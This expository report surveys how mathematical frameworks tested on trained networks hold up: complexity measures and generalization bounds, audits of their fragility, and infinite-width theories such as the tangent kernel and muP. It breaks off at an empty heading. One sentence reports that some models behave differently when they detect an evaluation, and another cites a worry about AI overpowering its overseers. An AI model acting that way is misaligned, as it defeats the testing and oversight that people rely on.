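# How often mathematical alignment frameworks hold up when tested on real neural networks

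## What it takes to test a mathematical framework on a neural network

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what people want it to do. Engineers mostly do this by training a model, testing it and changing the training. Some researchers also want mathematics that explains why training produces the systems it does. They have proposed many frameworks, which are sets of definitions and theorems meant to describe trained networks, or agents, in general. These frameworks draw on statistics, physics, information theory and the economics of rational choice. A theorem can be correct and still describe no network that anyone trains, so each framework needs to be tested on real networks.

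### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as an image or text in numerical form, passes it through a series of simple steps called layers, and returns an output. A small research network has thousands of parameters, and a large one can have hundreds of billions.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what else a deep learning system needs: data, a task and a learning rule. The task comes as a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. Training starts from random parameters and repeats one step:

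θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, uses only a small random batch of the data for each step. Researchers often save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints.

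A language model is a network whose basic task is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Most language models today are transformers, which use "attention" components to determine how much each earlier word contributes to the prediction.

The ultimate goal is generalization, which means doing well on data the network did not train on. If a network gets 1% of its training examples wrong and 6% of new ones, its generalization gap is five percentage points.

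Two pieces of mathematics come up again and again. A layer keeps most of its parameters in a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. A matrix stretches some directions of its input and shrinks others. Its singular values are the stretching factors, and the full list of them is the matrix's spectrum. If two of the values are large and a thousand are tiny, the matrix passes on almost nothing except two directions. (For square matrices researchers often use eigenvalues instead: the factors for those special directions that the matrix rescales without turning.)

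Rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same things. Suppose a theory gives each of four networks a complexity score, and researchers then measure the four generalization gaps. If the network with the higher score also has the larger gap in five of the six possible pairs, but not in the sixth, Kendall's version of the rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means the score does not help predict which network has the larger gap.

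As Simon and colleagues point out, an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value while a neural network trains, which few other sciences can match. The difficulty is that the network's parts interact in ways too complex for anyone to calculate. The same researchers are optimistic about theory, but they say it still plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

### Why alignment researchers want theory

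Testing models on new examples can miss large differences between them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with subject and object exchanged, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

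The standard test used data similar to the training data, so it measured in-distribution generalization. The exchanged sentences came from a different source and measured out-of-distribution generalization, which is what matters when a model encounters a situation its developers did not foresee. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They found cases in computer vision, medical imaging and clinical risk prediction, among other fields.

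In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of parentheses into valid and invalid. They deliberately chose training data that could be sorted perfectly by either of two rules. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other accepts it only if the parentheses nest properly. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings like ")(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule, some models followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first symbol, a shortcut they had not followed on the earlier strings.

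More tests of the familiar kind would not have separated them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that infinitely many processes could have produced the data in a given training window, to within any fixed tolerance, and that these processes diverge without limit outside it. No criterion that uses only data from inside the window can reliably pick the right one. A newer difficulty is that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

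*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a case for studying a model's internal structure. It says that training data shapes this structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations. Most current alignment methods act on the data and leave the rest to the training process. The paper argues that researchers have no basis for confidence in the result unless they understand the steps in between. One objection is that trial and error has brought AI this far without such understanding and may keep working. The paper responds that engineers also developed the steam engine by trial and error, until accidents at extreme pressures and temperatures made a theory of heat necessary. Another objection is that the understanding may be out of reach. The paper's reply is mostly hope, and it concedes that the degree of understanding safety requires may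 prove intractable.

The steam engine example is a reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that any current framework is the right one. Empirical methods can also predict how a model will behave. Without using a theorem, Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a model would follow on unusual strings by inspecting its attention patterns on ordinary ones.

Even a well-tested theory can fail under new conditions. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (2023) gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which predicted almost everything anyone could measure for two centuries but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Soares worries that an AI system able to overpower its overseers is in a different regime from any laboratory system, so the first real test of a theory is also the one it must not fail. Even if this view is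 too pessimistic, a framework's success on small networks does not show that it will hold on large ones.

### From theorem to network

Connecting a theorem to a particular network takes five things. The network should satisfy the theorem's assumptions at least roughly. The quantity in the theorem has to have a definition that makes sense for the network. Researchers usually can't calculate that quantity exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so they need an estimator, a procedure that computes an approximate value. The value should lead to a prediction that could turn out wrong. Finally, somebody should have a use for the prediction, such as choosing a training setting or rejecting an unsafe model.

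An invented example shows how one faulty step can undermine the others. A network has two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. A researcher wants to know how fragile it is, meaning how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. It is easy to prove that, for every a and b, the output changes by at most S times as much as the input, where S = (a² + b²)/2. A computer can calculate S immediately.

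When a = 1 and b = 1, the network returns its input unchanged and S is 1. When a = 100 and b = 0.01, the network still returns its input unchanged, but S is about 5,000. Ranking networks by S would therefore rate the second version as thousands of times more fragile than the first, although both compute the same function. The theorem still holds, but it gives an upper bound on fragility, and the researcher has used that bound as a measurement, so the link from quantity to prediction fails. Changing a network's parameters in this way is called reparametrization. When it leaves behaviour unchanged, it provides a demanding test that is easy to run, because a quantity that is supposed to track behaviour should not change either.

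Real cases break elsewhere. Many proofs that gradient descent works assume that the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl with no separate valleys. Everyone knows that network losses are not. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, asked the more useful question of whether the inequality at the heart of those proofs holds anyway along the path that training takes. They computed a ratio

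Σ ⟨∇F(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ / Σ (F(x_t) − F(x*))

where F is the loss, x_t the parameters at step t, and x* the end point of an earlier training run. The angle brackets measure how far the gradient lines up with the route from x* to x_t. Convexity guarantees a ratio of at least 1. A ratio K between 0 and 1 weakens the proof's guarantee by a factor of 1/K, and a negative ratio destroys it. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the ratio stayed above 0.5. For BERT it fell below 1 but stayed above 0.1, so the guarantee survives in a form up to ten times weaker. For GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, it was negative. One argument therefore holds up tolerably on one network and collapses on another, and nobody could have told which from the proof.

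Tran and colleagues also measured smoothness, the assumption that the gradient cannot change faster than some fixed rate, and concluded that none of the assumptions they tested reliably captured how well training goes. According to *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), the learning rates derived from proofs that rest on smoothness are tiny and constant, quite unlike the ones that work, so engineers have to tune by hand.

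A theory with a false assumption can still make correct predictions, so checking assumptions is a poor substitute for checking predictions. Suppose the loss along one direction w is exactly ½cw², where c is the curvature. The gradient is cw, so one training step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηc)w. If c exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so w changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step, and training diverges. Simon and colleagues describe how Cohen and colleagues (2021) looked for this threshold in three kinds of network, each trained on the whole dataset at every step. The largest curvature rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it, but training did not diverge. Real losses are not exactly quadratic, and later analysis traced the stability to the terms that the quadratic leaves out. The simple theory gave the correct threshold but wrongly predicted that training would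 diverge above it.

In other cases, it is unknown whether a link holds. Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all parameter settings at once by how well they fit the data. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) acknowledges that the theory's relevance to networks trained by gradient descent is a hypothesis, not a theorem.

### Five checks

This report uses the same five questions for each framework so that the cases can be compared. The questions were written for this report and aren't based on a field-wide standard.

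1. Can researchers estimate the quantity reliably? An estimator should return the right answer where someone knows it independently, and its output should not swing with settings that the theory leaves open.
2. Does the theory predict small networks? These include toy models, small networks trained on an artificial task whose right answer the researchers know in advance.
3. Does it predict large networks, of the kind that people train in order to use them?
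4. Does it beat a simpler baseline? If the training loss or a plain count of parameters forecasts the outcome just as well, the theory has added nothing to the forecast.
5. Does anyone use it? The clearest evidence is that people other than its proposers rely on it to train, inspect or constrain a model.

Simon and colleagues ask for much the same in their list of seven requirements for a theory of deep learning, including that it make predictions, be useful and be explicit about where it breaks down. They also want it to be intuitive and to start from first principles. The five checks leave out these last two requirements because careful readers could disagree about them indefinitely. The drawback is that a framework might fail most of the checks and still have taught people how to think about networks.

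Each check can be answered yes, no, mixed or untested, and a framework doesn't have to pass the checks in order. Engineers sometimes adopt a rule long before anyone can explain why it works, and a theory can predict large networks better than small ones if it relies on an approximation that improves with size.

### Why "how often" has no exact answer

The frameworks compared here bear on alignment and have been tested on trained networks. They are measures of generalization from statistical learning theory, theories of infinitely wide networks, singular learning theory, spectral analysis of weight matrices, information theory, and several theories of agents. They were chosen for their prominence, so the percentage that hold up would describe only this group, not all proposed frameworks.

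Publication bias further distorts the record. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) applies this idea to deep learning. When a study's chance of publication depends on its result, the published tests of a claim differ systematically from all the tests that people ran. According to *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), inventors tend to quietly abandon a new method that fails to beat existing ones, while an established method's failure to meet expectations is more likely to be published. The paper concerns benchmark performance, but frameworks probably suffer in the same way. When an obscure framework fails on its first network, the failure goes unpublished, while a famous framework attracts critics who publish. These effects bias a count of failures in opposite directions, but the unpublished failures probably matter more, if only because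 most frameworks are obscure. The published record therefore probably overstates how often frameworks hold up.

Researchers can publish many models before any is fit for use. Karl and colleagues cite the example of Roberts and colleagues (2021), who identified 2,212 studies of machine learning for detecting or forecasting COVID-19, screened them down to the 62 most promising, and found none of the models fit for clinical use.

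Many frameworks have never been tested on a trained network. For a theorem about an idealized agent, this may be because nobody has worked out what to measure. Even Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory of deep learning to arrive, warn that most large-scale quantities one can measure in a network do not seem to obey any simple general law.

A framework consists of several claims, and experiments test them one at a time, so the success rate depends on whether one counts claims or whole frameworks. The quadratic theory of gradient descent, for example, predicted a threshold that holds in real networks, but it also predicted that training would diverge, which does not happen. One of these two claims held up, and whether the framework as a whole succeeded depends on which one someone needed.

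## Measures of generalization tested on thousands of networks

A complexity measure is a number, computed from a trained network, that should rise and fall with the network's generalization gap. Researchers usually test a new theoretical quantity on a few networks of their own choosing, but since 2019 several teams have computed dozens of complexity measures on the same thousands of networks. Their studies are the closest available approximation to a base rate for how often a quantity from theory tracks the behaviour of real networks.

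### Generalization bounds

Many of the measures come from generalization bounds, which are theorems about how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Ignoring constants and small terms, a typical bound is

test error ≤ training error + √(C/n)

where n is the number of training examples and C is the complexity of the model. The inequality holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples. If the right-hand side exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

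Classical theory takes C from the hypothesis class, the set of all functions that an architecture can compute as its parameters vary. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match coin flips:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

Each σ_i is +1 or −1 at random, h ranges over the functions in the class, and R is 1 if every possible set of labels is matched by some function in the class.

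These bounds are useless for large networks. For an image classifier with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, using the parameter count as C gives a penalty of √33, so the bound allows an error of more than 570%. Theorists knew this by the mid-2010s. According to the blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, many hoped to show that the networks people train in practice are simple in some other sense, and to derive useful bounds from that.

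### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any training setting. A small version of the Inception image classifier reached 100% training accuracy with both the true and the random labels. On test images, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance for ten classes, after training on random ones. On ImageNet, which has a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

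Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture and training procedure, so any quantity that depends only on those two has the same value in both. But the generalization gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations, since a class that fits random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1. It also rules out uniform stability, a limit on how much the trained model can change when one training example changes, because that limit doesn't depend on the labels. Regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, couldn't explain the good result on true labels either, since switching off the two techniques in use lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

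*The paper that killed deep learning theory* suggests that if classical theory had been right, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels, or would have needed perhaps a hundred times as many steps as with the true labels. They needed 1.5 to 3.5 times as many. A commenter on the post objected that a standard 2014 textbook already covered bounds that treat simple and complicated functions in the same class differently, and that the experiment does not count against them. The objection is correct, but such a bound still needs a measure of complexity that works. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the part of the result that has survived, which is that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even if one counts only the functions that training can effectively reach.

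### Bounds that grow with more data

After 2016, theorists began to calculate C from the trained network itself. Two popular ingredients were the distance the weights had moved from their random starting point and the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is its largest singular value, so the product limits how much the whole network can amplify a change in its input.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed two of the new bounds for five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the number m of training examples grew, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, while the bounds rose roughly as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8. These networks were trained on a single example per step,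 and the bounds did better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found a problem with uniform convergence, the method of proof behind nearly all these bounds. A proof of this kind shows that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once, so the result holds for whichever function training produces. They built a linear classifier for which this fails, even if the class contains only the functions that training would produce, all of which have tiny test error.

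Each input in the example has a few coordinates that carry a signal about the label and a very large number that carry only noise. After one gradient step, the classifier has learned the signal, but it has also added up the noise from all its training examples. We multiply its output by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise almost nothing, because the new noise is unrelated to the stored noise. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the classifier has stored that noise. If we reverse the noise in the training example, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets it wrong.

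The classifier is therefore right on almost all new data but wrong on every example in the reversed training set. Reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original noise, so a uniform guarantee must also cover the reversed set, which requires allowing a gap of nearly 100%.

A similar thing happened in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different radius. Its test error fell steadily with more data. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. Their argument doesn't cover training with explicit regularization, or bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in only one direction. They say, however, that it is hard to make the existing tools one-sided.

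### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

A vacuous bound might still contain a useful quantity, because a number can be far too large and still put networks in the right order. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 measures this way. They varied seven hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer chooses before training:

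- batch size, the number of examples per step
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training
- learning rate
- depth, the number of layers
- width, the size of each layer
- weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero
- the optimizer, the particular version of gradient descent

Three values for each of seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, a type that scans an image with small filters. Five repeats on CIFAR-10 and another run on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. Each network trained until its loss reached about 0.01. Without this shared stopping point, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the final training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap between training and test performance.

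The first score was Kendall's rank correlation τ between the measure and the gap, over all the networks. It can flatter a poor measure. Imagine one that simply tracks depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. Depth has a large effect on the gap, so this measure reaches a τ of 0.362 without capturing anything else. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second score. They took small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, computed τ within each group, and averaged over all the groups for that hyperparameter to get ψ_i. The final score is the average over the seven hyperparameters:

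Ψ = (ψ_1 + ψ_2 + … + ψ_7) / 7

The depth-only measure has a Ψ of only 0.11 because it does not help with the other six. The table gives both scores for selected measures on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | How it works | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | mainly the product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from start | how far training moved the weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
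| Parameter count | number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Parameter norm | overall size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Training loss | what remains of the loss when training stops | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Gradient noise | variation between batches at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | combined strength of all routes from input to output | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes | tolerance to random changes in the weights | 0.293 | 0.360 |
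| Relative sharpness | tolerance to the worst change, relative to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Noisy true gap | the real gap plus random error of about two points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound tended to rank networks in the wrong order. Its correlation with the generalization gap was negative for all seven hyperparameters. For depth it was −0.908, meaning that deeper networks tended to have higher spectral complexity but smaller gaps. The bound did well on a separate test that ignores the direction of the relationship, since a consistently wrong measure still carries information, but most of that information was about depth.

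Sharpness measures did best. They are based on how far the weights can move before the network stops fitting its training data, defined here as reaching 10% training error. A solution is called flat if it tolerates large changes and sharp otherwise. PAC-Bayes bounds use random changes because they apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from around the trained ones. The top measure instead used the worst-case change, scaled to the size of each weight. Its Ψ was slightly higher than that of the noisy true gap, but its τ, which is computed over all networks together, was much lower.

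The appendix lists CIFAR-10 scores for 39 measures. Sixteen have a negative Ψ, although one of these, the inverse margin, has a positive Ψ in the main text. Only 15 of the 38 measures other than training loss score higher than it does. This is an easy version of the fourth check, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately held the loss almost constant, and about 40% of the measures passed it. That rate is for fairly small image classifiers, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and for measures that were already prominent enough to include. They did not test the tail exponent or the local learning coefficient, which later sections cover.

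### Averages and worst cases

Jiang and colleagues averaged their results over many settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that an average hides failures. They argued that a theory that claims to explain generalization should be judged by its weakest prediction. They trained 10,000 networks, ten for each setting, and compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as three blocks of layers against four. They discarded pairs whose difference in generalization gap was too small to distinguish from noise. Then, for each of 24 measures, they looked for the pair on which it did worst.

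Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair. This standard is harsh because one bad pair is enough to fail, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a starting point for finding causes. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. The exceptions included some norm-based measures that grew with the amount of data in small networks, the same problem that Nagarajan and Kolter had found. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. Many measures failed on most pairs, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. Width hardly affected the generalization gap, so only 328 of 4,000 pairs survived the noise filter and the test revealed little about it.

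The two studies also disagree about averages. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, whereas several of Jiang and colleagues' measures had correlations above 0.8 for depth. Dziugaite and colleagues point to possible reasons, including different hyperparameter ranges, noise, and dropout, which most of the earlier networks used and theirs did not. Whatever the reason, a measure's success rate depends heavily on which networks are trained. Still, when Dziugaite and colleagues used the measures to predict the size of the generalization gap, many had a smaller worst-case error than a baseline that always predicts the same number.

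The 24 measures in the harder test do not include worst-case sharpness, the measure that performed best in the 2019 study.

### The fragility audit

Earlier studies changed a training setting and checked whether the measure and the generalization gap moved in the same direction. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Louis looked for changes that leave test error almost the same and checked whether the measure stayed the same too. They also recorded whole curves as the dataset grew or as training continued, while the earlier work had mostly compared signs.

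Their main example is the path norm, one of the better measures in 2019. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds in an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. The version here also divides the sum by the number of training examples before taking the root. The path norm passes the reparametrization test from the previous section. For the network that multiplies by a and then by b, it is proportional to |ab|, which is the same for weights of 1 and 1 as for 100 and 0.01.

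The path norm was still unstable. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With gradient descent plus momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 on small training sets and fell steadily as they grew. With Adam, another optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and changed direction as the training sets grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it above 100,000 again, while test error barely changed.

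A plausible cause is that a classifier's answer depends only on which output is largest, so multiplying all the outputs by ten changes the path norm but leaves every answer the same. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps scaling up the outputs after the network has fitted its data, while momentum limits this growth. The path norm varied in much the same way even when divided by the margin (the correct output minus the largest other output), which should have corrected for the scaling.

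Jumps this large are unusual. Zhang and Louis also compared runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and calculated the typical ratio between their scores. The ratio was about 2.9 for the path norm and about 1.7 for the standard PAC-Bayes measure. It was around 10²⁸ for the product of spectral norms, probably because small differences multiply over many layers. A PAC-Bayes variant that accounts for the size of each weight varied by only 9%, and it had a respectable Ψ of 0.284 in the 2019 study. The parameter count didn't vary at all but ranks networks badly, so stability alone doesn't make a measure useful.

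Some researchers would defend the unstable measures by arguing that the optimizer affects which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis reply that a measure should change when, and only when, the predictions change. But McCoy and colleagues showed with their copies of BERT that networks with equal test error can make different predictions, so a measure that separates such networks might reflect a real difference between them.

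Another of Zhang and Louis's experiments avoids this difficulty. It uses networks whose normalization layers cancel the overall scale of the weights. They proved that training such a network with an exponentially growing learning rate, and matching changes to weight decay, produces exactly the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with larger weights. When they increased the growth rate in practice, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error hardly changed.

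The standard PAC-Bayes measure has a different weakness. Its formula is

√( (‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n )

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights, σ is the largest random noise they tolerate, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell at different rates as the training set grew. The measure gave nearly the same values and the same slope for all three. The formula suggests why: apart from n, the data affect it only through the size of the weights and their tolerance to noise. If three trained networks are alike in those two respects, they get the same score, however hard their tasks were.

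Even a tight bound can mislead about why a network generalizes. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues published very tight bounds by compressing a network and bounding the error of the compressed copy. Zhang and Louis found that the copy made many mistakes on its own training data, and that this training error rose towards the test error as the dataset grew. The complexity term, which is meant to explain generalization, barely changed. They think the tightness reflects the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes.

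### A bound on functions instead of weights

One bound did much better in the audit. It ignores the trained weights and starts from the probability P that an architecture with random weights computes a function that fits all the training labels. For a task with two classes, the error ε of a function drawn at random from those that fit satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

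where δ and γ are small chances of failure. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and δ and γ are both 0.01. If the architecture favoured no labelling over any other, P would be 2^−10,000 and the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing. If P is e^−1,000, which is still a minute number, the bound is about 9.7%. The architecture generalizes because it makes the true labels far more probable than most others. Since P depends on the labels, the bound can also separate real labels from random ones, which the classical bounds could not do.

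The bound put the three datasets in the right order, fell with the error as the data grew, and rose as Zhang and Louis randomized more labels. They also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same shuffle to every image doesn't affect a fully connected network, because its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. Its test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. With a different random shuffle for training and test images, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%.

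Part of this success follows from the formula, which doesn't include the optimizer or the learning rate. Changing them can't affect the bound, so the bound can't explain why one training recipe works better than another. Nobody can calculate P exactly for a large network, so Zhang and Louis estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an infinitely wide version of the network. That version doesn't learn features, the internal representations adapted to the data that account for much of a real network's advantage on some tasks. The bound also gives only one value for each combination of architecture and dataset, so two networks that differ only in their random starting weights would get the same value even if they behave differently on unusual inputs.

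### Competition from a test set

Counting a model's mistakes on held-out examples shows how well it does on more data of the same kind. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that this gives a sharp estimate of the error, though it explains almost nothing about why the error is low. Because this estimate is already available, it is hard for a complexity measure to pass the fourth check as a practical forecast.

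Sharpness has the strongest case for passing the fifth check. Zhang and Louis note that sharpness-aware minimization, which trains networks to have low loss throughout a small region around their weights, typically improves accuracy. The norms do well on the first check because a computer can calculate them directly, whereas sharpness requires a search and a cut-off, such as 10% training error, that the theory doesn't fix. This evidence doesn't settle the third check for language models, because all four studies of trained networks from 2019 onwards used image classifiers or small artificial tasks.

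A measure of generalization would be most useful for alignment in situations unlike the training data, where no test set exists. These studies compared generalization gaps on held-out data from the same source as the training data, so they provide no evidence about such situations. Even a perfect measure of that gap would have given nearly identical scores to Li and colleagues' parenthesis-sorting transformers, although they followed different rules on unfamiliar strings.

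## Theories of infinitely wide networks

The bound that did best in Zhang and Louis's audit relied on a model of an infinitely wide network. Nobody can build such a network, but theorists study it because the behavior of very large systems is often easier to calculate than that of medium-sized ones. Simon and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which accurately describes a real container of gas.

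A wider network has more units in each layer, and each unit adds up the signals from all the units in the layer below, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random, so with thousands of units these sums follow a bell curve, and theorists can calculate how the outputs for different inputs are correlated. But during training, all the weights change at once and affect each other. The theories below differ in how they scale the weights as the width grows, and this scaling determines what an infinitely wide network can learn.

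### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described training with a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number. Theirs measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and the gradients are taken over all the parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. When the loss is half the squared error, one small training step changes the output for any input x by

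Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

where the x_i are the training inputs and the y_i the correct answers. This holds for any network if the steps are small enough, but K normally changes as the parameters change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with a suitable scaling, K stays constant throughout training as the width goes to infinity.

A constant K makes the equation linear, so theorists can solve it. The error splits into separate components, and each shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component. At t = 5, a component with λ = 1 has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%. The theory predicts that a network first learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

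A network with one hidden layer of n units shows why K stops changing. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_i φ(w_i x)

where a_i and w_i are weights and φ is a simple nonlinear function. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1 and all the units push in the same direction. With 10,000 units, each term in the sum has to change by only 0.01. With a million units, each has to change by 0.001. In the limit, no single unit changes noticeably, but together they still move the output. The gradients depend on the units, so K stays fixed too.

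The theory is unrealistic because each hidden unit hardly changes during training, so the network can only combine the features it started with. Jacot and colleagues point out that the lower layers still contribute to learning, because their tiny changes add up, but they don't develop new features.

In experiments with points on a circle and with MNIST digits, wide networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Simon and colleagues report that the theory often overestimates how many examples ordinary networks need, because these networks can learn features that suit the data. The theory may still apply to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a language model in a nearly linear way. Researchers already use tangent-kernel methods to trace a model's outputs back to its training data.

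### The mean-field limit

Around 2018, several groups scaled the sum over units by 1/n instead of 1/√n. Raising the output by 1 then requires each term in the sum to change by about 1, whatever the width, so the units' weights have to move away from their initial values and the features change. The mathematics is harder, but theorists can follow the distribution of the weights instead of individual units. This is called a mean-field limit, after the physics method of replacing many separate interactions with their average.

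Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) that shows both kinds of training, which researchers call rich and lazy, in a network of only 200 units. The experimenters trained the network to imitate a smaller one with three units, and varied only a multiplier on its output. In the rich case, with a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions that the smaller network used. In the lazy case, with a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

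The early mean-field results covered only networks with one hidden layer. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the idea to deep networks in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. They wrote each training setting as a base value multiplied by a power of the width, and worked out which powers keep training from diverging or stalling. Some workable choices leave the network's features fixed during training, and the rest let them change. The maximal-update parametrization, or muP, lets every layer change as much as it can without making training diverge.

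### The scaling rule for one layer

A hidden unit computes h = Σ w_j x_j from n inputs, each of size about 1. In muP the initial weights are random with variance 1/n, so a typical weight is about 1/√n. The n random terms partly cancel, so their sum is only about √n times the size of one term, and h starts at about 1 for any width.

Training updates behave differently. Adam, in a common description, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. It also chooses the direction of each change from the inputs themselves, so the changes line up instead of cancelling, and h moves by about nη. To keep that movement the same when the width is multiplied by m, the learning rate has to be divided by m:

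η = η_base / m

Suppose an engineer finds that 0.001 is the best rate at width 256 and wants to train a network 32 times as wide.

| | Width 256 | Width 8,192, same rate | Width 8,192, muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical initial weight | 0.0625 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Initial size of h | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00003125 |
| Change in h after one step | 0.256 | 8.192 | 0.256 |

Without the correction, the first step would change h by eight times its original size. Other layers need different rules. For example, the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers, looks up one entry instead of adding up n terms, so its learning rate stays the same at every width.

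Yang and colleagues tested muP in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). In simple image classifiers, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard parametrization but stayed the same under muP. They then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

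### Who uses muP, and why it works

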